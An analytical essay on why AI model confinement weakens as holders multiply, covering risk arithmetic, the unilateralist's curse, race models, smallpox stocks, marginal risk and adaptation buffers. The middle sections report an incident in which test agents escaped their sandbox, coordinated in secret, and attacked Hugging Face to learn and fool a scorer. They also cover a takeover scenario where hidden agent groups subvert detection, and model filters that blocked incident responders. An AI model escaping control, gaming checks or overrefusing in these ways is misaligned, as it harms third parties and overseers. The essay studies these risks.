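If several parties hold a dangerous model, confinement protects everybody else only until one holder stops confining its copy. Two very careful holders might keep their copies confined for decades, but with fifty moderately careful holders, at least one would probably stop within a year. Rivalry shortens the time further, because a holder has less reason to confine its copy once a competitor has stopped confining its own.

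### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose N holders each have a dangerous model, and each has the same chance p of freeing its copy in a given year, either by running it without restrictions or by publishing the weights. One holder keeps its copy confined for the year with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one frees its copy is therefore

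1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p for a real holder, so the values in this table are invented.

| Holders | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | almost 100% |

A holder with a 5% chance of freeing its copy each year (p = 5%) is not especially reckless, since it would keep the copy confined for 20 years on average. The chance that somebody has freed a copy reaches one half after 13.5 years if there is one such holder, but after 16 months if there are ten, because ten holders go through ten holder-years every calendar year.

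The number of holders is also likely to grow as others steal the model or train an equivalent one. The next table also uses invented numbers. It starts with two holders, doubles their number every year and keeps p at 5%.

| Year | Holders | Chance that somebody frees a copy that year | Chance that somebody has done so by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
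| 3 | 8 | 34% | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 56% | 79% |
| 5 | 32 | 81% | 96% |

If the number of holders had stayed at two, the chance after five years would be 40%. If holders were more careful, with p at 1% instead of 5%, the chance would pass one half early in the sixth year instead of late in the third, a delay of only about two years.

N is the number of people or organisations that can free a copy on their own, not the number of running instances. A company with thousands of instances under one security team may count as one holder, but if any of its 50 employees could take the model file, N is closer to 51. For LLaMA, N included every researcher Meta had approved for access.

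### Why well-meaning holders release too often

A holder doesn't have to be greedy or malicious to free its copy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who care only about the common good. Each can take some action alone, such as publishing a discovery, and wants to do so only if the action's true value to everybody, V, is positive. None of them knows V. Each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

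Suppose that publishing a model's weights would do more harm than good, so V is negative. Most holders will estimate that V is negative and keep the weights private. But a holder who overestimates V enough to think it's positive will publish them, and the others can't take the file back. Whether the weights stay private therefore depends on the most optimistic holder's estimate.

The chance that one holder makes this mistake is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. The chance that at least one of N holders makes it is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues use errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so V = −1 means the harm is about as large as a typical error. With four holders, the chance of a mistaken release is then about 50%. The same assumptions give these results for other cases.

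| Holders | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 68% | 6.5% |

The problem is worst when the harm is modest compared with how much people disagree about it. If publishing a model would obviously be catastrophic, even 50 well-meaning holders would probably all refrain. But if some experts consider the model dangerous and others consider it useful and fairly harmless, a few holders are enough to make release likely.

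Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism independently and published it.

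The table covers a single decision, while the yearly formula assumes a new risk of release every year. If holders rarely change their minds, the optimists release the model early and only the cautious ones remain, so the yearly risk falls. But new holders bring new opinions, and an existing holder may reconsider when its money runs out or its leadership changes.

### Can holders correct for their own optimism?

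Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways of doing this.

The simplest approach is for the holders to share evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. This takes time, and people often still disagree afterwards. The evidence may also be dangerous to share, and holders may not know who the others are. For example, a government that stole a model is unlikely to tell the developer.

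A holder can also correct its estimate of a release's value without talking to anyone. Its choice to release only matters if everybody else would refrain, so it should estimate the value on the assumption that it is the most optimistic holder. In the paper's example, the true value is as likely to be good as bad, and typical errors are as large as typical true values. A single agent should then act whenever its estimate is above 0. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54, and with four to 1. A holder that sees a small benefit in publishing should therefore keep the weights private if three others could publish and haven't. But the holder has to guess how many others have the model, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people will typically find this method infeasible.

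Finally, holders can keep their own opinions and let somebody else decide. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, but the group would depend on that person's judgement, and hardly anyone would accept the rule. More realistic options are to obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would go. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

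Each version has weaknesses. If companies defer to national law, the country with the most favourable view of release will allow it, so the curse applies among countries instead of companies. A vote restrains only those who accept the result, and Bostrom and colleagues imagine a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among holders excludes everyone else who would suffer the consequences. It also excludes developers who decided not to build the model because they thought it too dangerous, which makes a vote for release more likely.

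Others doubt that unilateral action is a problem at all. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues' own paper concedes that history doesn't clearly support its principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably disagreed, and many people are glad he did. The paper also suggests, however, that successes may be better remembered than failures.

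The case for the principle is stronger for model weights than for most leaks, because a holder that wrongly keeps a model private can publish it later but can't undo a mistaken publication. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that publication is irreversible.

### How rivalry lowers caution

In the unilateralist's curse, the holders all want what is best for everyone, but companies and governments also want to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI.

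Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

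If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. Say the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader therefore stays ahead only if its safety is no higher than Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety of 50%. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 10%, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 at that smaller lead raises its safety to 20%.

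In this model, when no team knows even its own capability, each chooses a safety level s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the largest capability a team can have. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose 50% and five teams each choose 20%. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that see they are closely matched choose lower safety levels.

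In every version that Armstrong and colleagues try, the risk falls when enmity is lower or when μ is larger, meaning that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Adding competitors can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3% at μ = 5. The risk falls at μ = 5 because only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

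The model also assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, developers who ignore safety move faster, but only they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. A company has a much stronger reason to be careful if it would bear the damage from its own carelessness.

Models of AI races also disagree about whether secrecy makes them safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance when either could cause a disaster for both. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, whereas ignorance made the teams safer in Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model. Basing a secrecy policy on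 either result alone would be unwise.

### When a rival has already opened its box

*Racing to the Precipice* is about a race to build the first AI, in which only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. But once several parties hold a finished model, any of them can cause harm. Each must keep deciding whether to confine its copy, and that decision depends on what the others have already done.

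Suppose, using invented numbers, that each free copy has a 10% chance per year of causing a disaster that would cost every holder $100 million, and that a holder would earn an extra $8 million by freeing its own copy. When more copies are already free, the disaster is more likely to happen anyway, so freeing another copy adds less risk.

| Copies already free | Risk added by one more | Expected cost to its holder | Extra earnings |
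|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $10 million | $8 million |
| 1 | 9% | $9 million | $8 million |
| 2 | 8.1% | $8.1 million | $8 million |
| 3 | 7.3% | $7.3 million | $8 million |

Every profit-seeking holder keeps its copy confined while two or fewer copies are free. Once three are free, each remaining holder gains by freeing its own copy. It can truthfully say that its copy makes little difference, as Presser did when he mirrored LLaMA.

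Competition can start this chain sooner. If one company lets its model work unattended for days and takes customers from a rival that only allows set tasks, the rival may gain $12 million rather than $8 million by doing the same. In that case, one unconfined copy is enough to lead all the other holders to stop confining theirs.

The chain depends on the disaster being a single event that hurts everybody. If each free copy commits separate frauds, the tenth does as much damage as the first, and its holder can't use the other nine as an excuse. The chain also breaks if courts make each holder pay for the damage its own copy does, because what a holder owes then doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

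Governments may follow similar reasoning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This can happen even when the rival isn't ahead. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction could cause an enormous explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

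### Holders are neither independent nor alike

The formula assumes that holders decide independently, but companies in one country face the same laws, investors and crises. Suppose there are ten holders, and in nine years out of ten none of them frees its copy. In the tenth year, a war or intense price competition gives each holder a 50% chance of freeing its copy. Each holder's average is still 5% a year, but the chance that at least one copy becomes free in a given year is only 10%, compared with 40% for independent holders. In a crisis year, however, about five holders free their copies.

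Differences between holders have the opposite effect. If nine would never free their copies and one has a 50% chance of doing so, the average is again 5%, but the chance that somebody does it is 50%. The least careful holder matters much more than the typical one, and some developers have particular reasons to publish their weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the French company Mistral presents open-weight models as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI, and that Meta had consistently favoured open releases. Meta nevertheless kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, so a holder's past releases don't reliably predict what it will do next.

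After a public release, the gradual growth of N no longer matters. If a million people download a model and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running it without restrictions, the chance that somebody does so is above 99.99%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that open-weight models spread across borders. If comparable models soon become public, confinement therefore lasts about as long as the open-weight lag, which has recently been around six months. The formula is more useful for models that every holder keeps private.

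States may be the holders least likely to share a powerful model, since a state that has stolen or built one has good reason to keep it to itself. Four governments kept the workings of the hydrogen bomb secret for years, but they still built the bombs. An intelligence agency could likewise guard a model's weights closely while letting its own copy work freely on foreign networks. State secrecy keeps N small, but p depends on how the state uses the model. A state might still confine its copy because it fears losing control of the model or revealing that it has one.

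### Two declared stocks of smallpox

Smallpox is an example of very few holders confining something dangerous for decades. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The variola virus that causes it survives in two authorised stocks, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk.

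According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), scientists may work with live virus only in the highest-security laboratories at these two sites, and only with WHO's permission. No other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's DNA, and nobody may try to make live virus from DNA. Inspectors visit both sites every two years. They inspected VECTOR in November 2025, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*, and the Atlanta site in spring 2026, where they found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026).

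Smallpox hasn't returned in more than 40 years, or over 80 holder-years. If each holder had a 5% yearly chance of letting the virus out, the chance of a record this good would be less than 2%. At 1% a year, it would be about 45%. The record suggests that a few closely inspected holders can keep the yearly risk well below the 5% used in the examples above.

Even for smallpox, the count of holders was wrong. In June 2014, 16 forgotten vials turned up in another American facility, and six contained variola that was still viable after decades in storage. Governments also disagree about whether anyone should keep the official stocks. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly said that the two laboratories should eventually destroy them, but Dawn reports that Russia and the United States want to preserve them and that the argument has recurred since 1986.

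Destroying both stocks of variola, the smallpox virus, would no longer eliminate it for good. WHO's *The Independent Advisory Group on Public Health Implications of Synthetic Biology Technology* (2015) includes the conclusions of a scientific working group, which noted that the genetic sequences of more than 45 variola samples were public. The working group thought a skilled technician, or undergraduates who worked with viruses, could recreate variola in a relatively simple laboratory. This would take deliberate and sustained effort, but the working group concluded that the risk of smallpox returning could "never be fully eradicated". The advisory group itself concluded that the risk had increased and that destroying the stocks could be undone.

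Two years later, in July 2017, Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* reported that David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta had built a related virus, horsepox, from pieces of DNA. The work cost about $100,000 plus labour. Horsepox seems to have died out in nature and is harmless to people, but Evans wanted to prove that the method worked. He said he had been telling the WHO for years that it was possible.

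The horsepox project also resembles the unilateralist's curse. Seth Lederman's company, Tonix, paid for the work, which took place in Canada, so the American rules that come with federal research grants didn't apply. Lederman told Michigan Public (2018) that success had seemed so unlikely that they may have spent less time on the implications than people would expect. Two journals turned the paper down, but their refusals didn't keep it from the public, because a third published it in January 2018. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* calls it ill-advised to publish the full method, though it acknowledges that other virologists saw no major technical advance.

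### Where smallpox and software differ

Guarding the existing copies of the smallpox virus or an AI model doesn't stop a newcomer from making another. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information is increasingly the main security concern in biology, ahead of physical materials. Someone who obtains the genetic sequence of variola, the smallpox virus, still has to build the virus in a laboratory, whereas a model consists entirely of information, so anyone who obtains the file can copy it in hours without special skill.

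That person also has to get the DNA, and suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences. However, Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, found that screening didn't cover most firms. The horsepox work led the US government and DNA suppliers to consider stricter checks, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Someone who copies a model's weights doesn't have to order anything that would reveal what the file is.

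The biggest difference between smallpox and AI models is probably what the holders stand to gain from release. The two smallpox laboratories don't lose customers by keeping the virus locked up, and no competitor profits by letting it out. AI companies face both pressures. It would also be hard to believe that releasing smallpox is a good idea, since the disease spreads by itself and WHO estimated in 2015 that 3.6 billion people under 40 had never had the vaccine. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, smallpox belongs in the column where V is −3 or worse. Many developers sincerely believe that publishing a powerful model does more good than harm, so AI models more likely belong in the column where V is −1. In that column, five holders are enough to make a mistaken release more likely than not.

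## What does confining one copy still achieve when other copies are free?

If someone else is already running an equivalent model without restrictions, confining another copy does little to prevent misuse, because people can use the unrestricted one. Confinement still reduces the risk that the model itself will do something harmful, since every unrestricted copy adds to that risk, and a copy inside a leading developer may add much more than one on rented chips. Confinement can also help before any unrestricted copy exists, because it gives others some months to prepare.

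### Misuse when an equal model is already available

A criminal who wants help with an attack doesn't care whose model provides it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as the risk of deliberate misuse they add beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. Advice on making explosives is dangerous, but a model that gives it has low marginal risk if anyone can find the same advice with a search engine.

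Their method for estimating marginal risk has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom, an analyst would do the following:

1. Define the threat, including who the criminals are and how they would use the model.
2. Estimate how much of this crime happens without the model.
3. Check how well existing defences, such as backups, limit the damage.
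4. Produce evidence of how much the model would add.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

A developer can use the same steps to decide whether confining its own copy still matters, but its estimate of existing crime has to include what criminals do with the free model. Suppose hackers break into 600 companies a year without any such model, and the first free model raises this to 1,000. A second, equally capable model raises it only to 1,020, because a few criminals find it cheaper or easier to use. Confining the second model prevents 20 break-ins a year, whereas keeping both confined would have prevented 420.

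Confining one copy still has some benefit, because a free model can be inconvenient to use. Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of hardware or an account with a company that hosts it. Kapoor and colleagues note that hosting companies know which models they run and may be able to help developers monitor how those models are used. A criminal who wants to avoid both the cost of hardware and the monitoring would gain from an unrestricted model on an easy-to-use website, even if an equally capable one was already free to download.

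Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most past studies hadn't clearly assessed the marginal risk. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is low. They considered it low in some cases, such as using models to find software flaws automatically, but they wrote in February 2024, when models were much worse at hacking. They also expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

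Critics can object that this reasoning uses a baseline that keeps moving. If ten releases in a row each raise crime by 5% over the previous level, each looks fairly harmless, but together they raise crime by 63%. The reasoning can also become circular when every holder justifies releasing a copy by pointing to copies that others have released or soon will, as the people who mirrored LLaMA did.

Marginal risk is still the right measure for a company that can't influence what the others do. But the leading developers can influence each other, so one that frees its model because a rival might is partly responsible for the baseline against which marginal risk is measured.

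### When the model itself does the harm

The definition that Kapoor and colleagues use covers only deliberate misuse. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for, by pursuing a task in a way its operator didn't intend. A second unrestricted copy is of little extra use to a criminal who already has one, but it adds another chance of this unintended harm.

Suppose 100 copies are free, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Freeing one more copy with the same risk raises it to 63.8%, so confining that copy hardly matters. But suppose the extra copy has a 10% risk because it has far more hardware and privileged access to important systems. Leaving it free would raise the total to 67.1%, so confining it lowers the total by nearly 4 percentage points.

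If the other copies have a combined risk of R and this copy has a risk of q, confining this copy lowers the total risk by q × (1 − R). The benefit therefore shrinks as the number of other free copies grows.

| Other free copies, at 1% each | Total risk if this copy is confined | If it is free, at 1% | If it is free, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
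| 500 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% |

With 500 free copies, confining one copy has almost no benefit, but only because the table shows the chance of at least one disaster. That is the right measure if a single disaster would end civilisation. If the disasters are more like serious break-ins, their number matters too. A hundred copies that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year will cause one a year on average, and adding a copy with a 10% chance raises the average to 1.1. Confining that copy prevents an average of one disaster every ten years, however many other copies are free.

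Real copies wouldn't be independent either, because copies of the same weights share the same flaws. A situation that makes one of them misbehave could make many misbehave at once. Confining one copy would do little to prevent this, but it could keep the copy with the most hardware and access from taking part.

Nobody knows whether a developer's copy is ten times as risky as a typical free one. The best evidence so far comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

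### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model tries to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent (an instance that works on a task with tools) to work alone and without open internet access.

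According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up. They found flaws in a shared service that supplied them with software, and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then attacked other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports findings by two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, about the week from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but they worried that the automatic scorer would detect this. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's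 version of the scorer didn't check for this kind of cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

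Hugging Face itself caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July.

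### How OpenAI stopped the agents

The agents had escaped their confinement but were still running on machines that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's technical report lists what the company did once it understood the problem. On 20 July it blocked the test from running, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and cut off outgoing network access for the test environment. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's whole family and locked down the weights. Two days later it stopped all remaining training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

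On 29 July the developer found another snapshot from the same family still in use and shut that down too. The developer needed more than a week to find every running version, even though it was searching its own systems during an emergency.

OpenAI's summary mentions no loss of weights, though it doesn't expressly rule one out. Other secrets did get out, including at least one digital key that let its holder create administrator access to the shared service and ended up on an outside site. If the agents had copied the weights to a machine elsewhere, none of OpenAI's measures would have stopped that copy.

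So the incident counts both for and against confinement. OpenAI's restrictions failed to keep the agents away from other companies, but OpenAI could still switch the agents off because it controlled the hardware and, apparently, the only copies of the weights. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced on 23 July that cites the incident, would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. But such a law can't give a developer control over copies on other people's machines.

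An off switch also helps little if the company doesn't know it should use it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

### Does the danger depend on the instance?

The argument against confining a single copy starts from the premise that any running copy is dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against a strong version of that premise, because instances with the same weights behaved very differently. Some agents read the messages, called the plan unethical and refused to take part. Agents were more likely to join the exchange when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In OpenAI's later experiments, the setup it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers could make a model more than 100 times less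 likely to compromise outside systems.

A hundredfold reduction would turn a 10% yearly risk into 0.1%. OpenAI itself reported the hundredfold figure, for one kind of misbehaviour in one test, so it is a poor guide to other dangers. Still, it is some evidence that the way a holder runs a model can matter as much as the weights.

The scale of the attack also depended on the holder. The 1,200 agents shared discoveries and divided the work, so an agent that got stuck could use what another had found. The holder with 16 GPUs in the earlier example could run only a small group of agents.

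Some researchers worry most that the agents were already inside a developer. After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A free copy on rented chips would have to break into a developer before it could gain such access.

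Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, explains how this could lead to a takeover. Cotra was one of the investigators but was giving her personal view. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden group of instances inside an AI company and interfere with the systems that should detect it. They bring newer, more capable models into the group while the company hands more and more of its work to AI. Eventually the group controls the company and its future models, and by then governments and armies may depend on them.

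Cotra wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and that the best agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The percentage is only her impression. The agents she studied were trying to pass a test, and she says they didn't try very hard to be sneaky or play a long game. But in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent disguised actions as something else, in a more sophisticated way than she had seen before.

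If Cotra is right about where the danger comes from, a developer should confine its own copy even when hundreds of others are free, because its agents start inside the company, near its next models and with a great deal of hardware. Most free copies have none of these. If the danger comes instead from a model that spreads by breaking into ordinary computers, the developer's copy is less special, because many free copies would have the same opportunity and their holders may not be watching them.

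### A free model helped the victim

Free copies can also reduce harm. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models hosted by their developers, but the models' filters blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack material. Willison quotes Hugging Face's explanation that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and was able to do the analysis. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the company complained that its investigators had to obey usage policies while the attacker didn't.

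This complicates the calculation in the marginal-risk example. If a free model lets criminals commit 20 more break-ins but helps companies stop 30, releasing it does more good than harm. Nobody has counted either number for GLM-5.2, and one investigation doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers in general.

Defenders also may not need the weights. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models. If Hugging Face had been in the programme during the attack, it might not have needed an open-weight model. But under such a programme the developer decides who counts as a defender, and a small company may not think of applying until it is under attack.

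### What six months could be used for

When a model first reaches a dangerous ability, there may be no free copy yet. Open-weight models have recently lagged the most capable models by about six months, so the public may not get a copy for about that long.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, thinks this lead could be enough to deal with open-weight models that might try to take over. Suppose the large companies learn to align their models, so that the models reliably do what people want. An equally capable open-weight model would still be dangerous, because anyone could retrain it. But the companies would have about six months to warn everybody, prepare defences and work out a strategy. Even after that, Alexander expects the defenders to have the advantage.

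All of this depends on the companies aligning their own models, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a leading laboratory. Until a developer can trust its own model, it can't rely on that model to prepare the world for the next free one, and it has to confine the model partly to protect itself.

Alexander takes a different view of misuse by people. He argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, even excessively, once one has happened, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for a first small disaster would be too late. A takeover by a superintelligent AI meets this condition because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking does not, because criminals would first do billions of dollars of damage, and the government would then act long before the internet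 collapsed.

Alexander applies this reasoning to biological attacks too, with less confidence. Most people who attempt them are bad at it, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, and that a small attack at that earlier stage will frighten governments into banning dangerous models.

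A ban can stop new releases but can't recall the model that the attacker used, so this plan works only if the first attack comes while public models are still much less dangerous than they will become. Alexander acknowledges that attacks may be too rare for one to come in time. If people attempt one every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in a given six months is about 22%. At four attempts a year, it is 86%. He expects AI to make attempts more common and more deadly, and thinks hacking would get the public's attention anyway.

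Open-weight models also improve in jumps, so the public could go directly from a model that barely helps to one that helps a great deal. That is a good reason to confine a model with a new biological ability, even if the confinement will last only months.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for making use of the time before a disaster rather than trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper to reach over time. She compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few large plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner argues that trying to keep a dangerous level of AI from everyone forever would become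 similarly invasive and would still fail.

Toner calls the period between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. To defend against hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building defensive tools with the best models available, and planning how to recover from a large attack. To defend against biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and means these suggestions only as a sketch.

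Bernardi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that relying only on restricting AI models becomes less feasible as the cost of development falls. They want to complement such restrictions with adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities developers create and how those abilities spread.

Toner also wants to make the buffer longer. Developers can delay the spread of a model, for example by keeping its weights private. Researchers can also forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it, so that preparations start earlier. If a developer finishes a model in January and an equally capable open-weight model appears in July, the time defenders have to prepare depends on when they learn of the dangerous ability.

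| When defenders learn of the ability | Time before the free copy appears |
|---|---|
| October, from a forecast | 9 months |
| January, when the developer finishes the model | 6 months |
| April, when the developer releases it | 3 months |
| July, from the first attack with a free copy | None |

In this example, a good forecast is worth as much as three more months of confinement, and it doesn't require anyone to keep a secret.

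### Can defenders finish in time?

No study seems to have tested whether defenders can finish such preparations in six months, but OpenAI's response to its own incident gives some idea. On 5 July it discovered that agents had taken over the shared service, and by the next day it had blocked the flaws it knew about and reported the main one to the service's developer. That was very fast, but the agents got through another flaw two days later, so fixing known flaws helps only if the attacker can't easily find more.

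Larger repairs took longer. OpenAI was still building more isolated test environments on 26 August, more than five weeks after it understood what had happened, and some research was waiting for security upgrades. OpenAI has plenty of money and engineers and controls its own systems. A small hospital lacks these advantages and may depend on old equipment that the maker no longer repairs.

Some biological defences can be put in place within six months. Governments can buy masks, and companies that sell DNA can start checking more orders. A universal flu vaccine would probably take longer, since researchers have sought one for decades. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. She is also pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that new threats arrive while defenders are still dealing with earlier ones.

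A delay can be useful even when it is much too short for a complete defence, provided that defenders use it to start work. If half of the vulnerable companies repair their systems before a free copy appears, criminals have half as many easy targets.

OpenAI started too late, although it had better information than anyone else. Its full response came on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs in late May. That delay is almost a third of a six-month buffer.

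### Does a secret lead warn anybody?

A developer that confines a dangerous model and tells nobody gives the rest of the world no time to prepare. For example, only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind the July attack, so Hugging Face had no reason to expect such an attacker. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. The public got this useful warning because the model's confinement had failed.

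Companies have reasons to keep quiet. An announcement shows rivals what is possible and makes the weights more attractive to foreign spies. It may also attract regulators' attention. Cotra isn't sure there will be another warning as clear as this one, because future agents could hide their actions better and companies could cover up the problem.

A developer can warn the people who need to know without publishing everything. If its model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the developer can tell the program's maker, as OpenAI did in July. It can also describe what the model can do without explaining how, or let outside testers confirm the claim. Such warnings work best against hacking, because one company can often fix the flaw. No company can issue a fix for a new way of making a pathogen, and a detailed warning might help an attacker.

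### If AI speeds up AI research

The lag of about six months comes from a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems do more of that research, the lag could become shorter or longer, depending on who has those systems.

Suppose followers are six months of ordinary research behind a new model. If AI doubles everyone's speed, they catch up in three months, so defenders have half as long. Suppose instead that the leader keeps its best research model private and works at three times the old speed, while the followers have weaker models and work at 1.5 times. The followers reach the new model's level after four months. By then the leader has done another 12 months of ordinary research, which the followers need another eight months to match.

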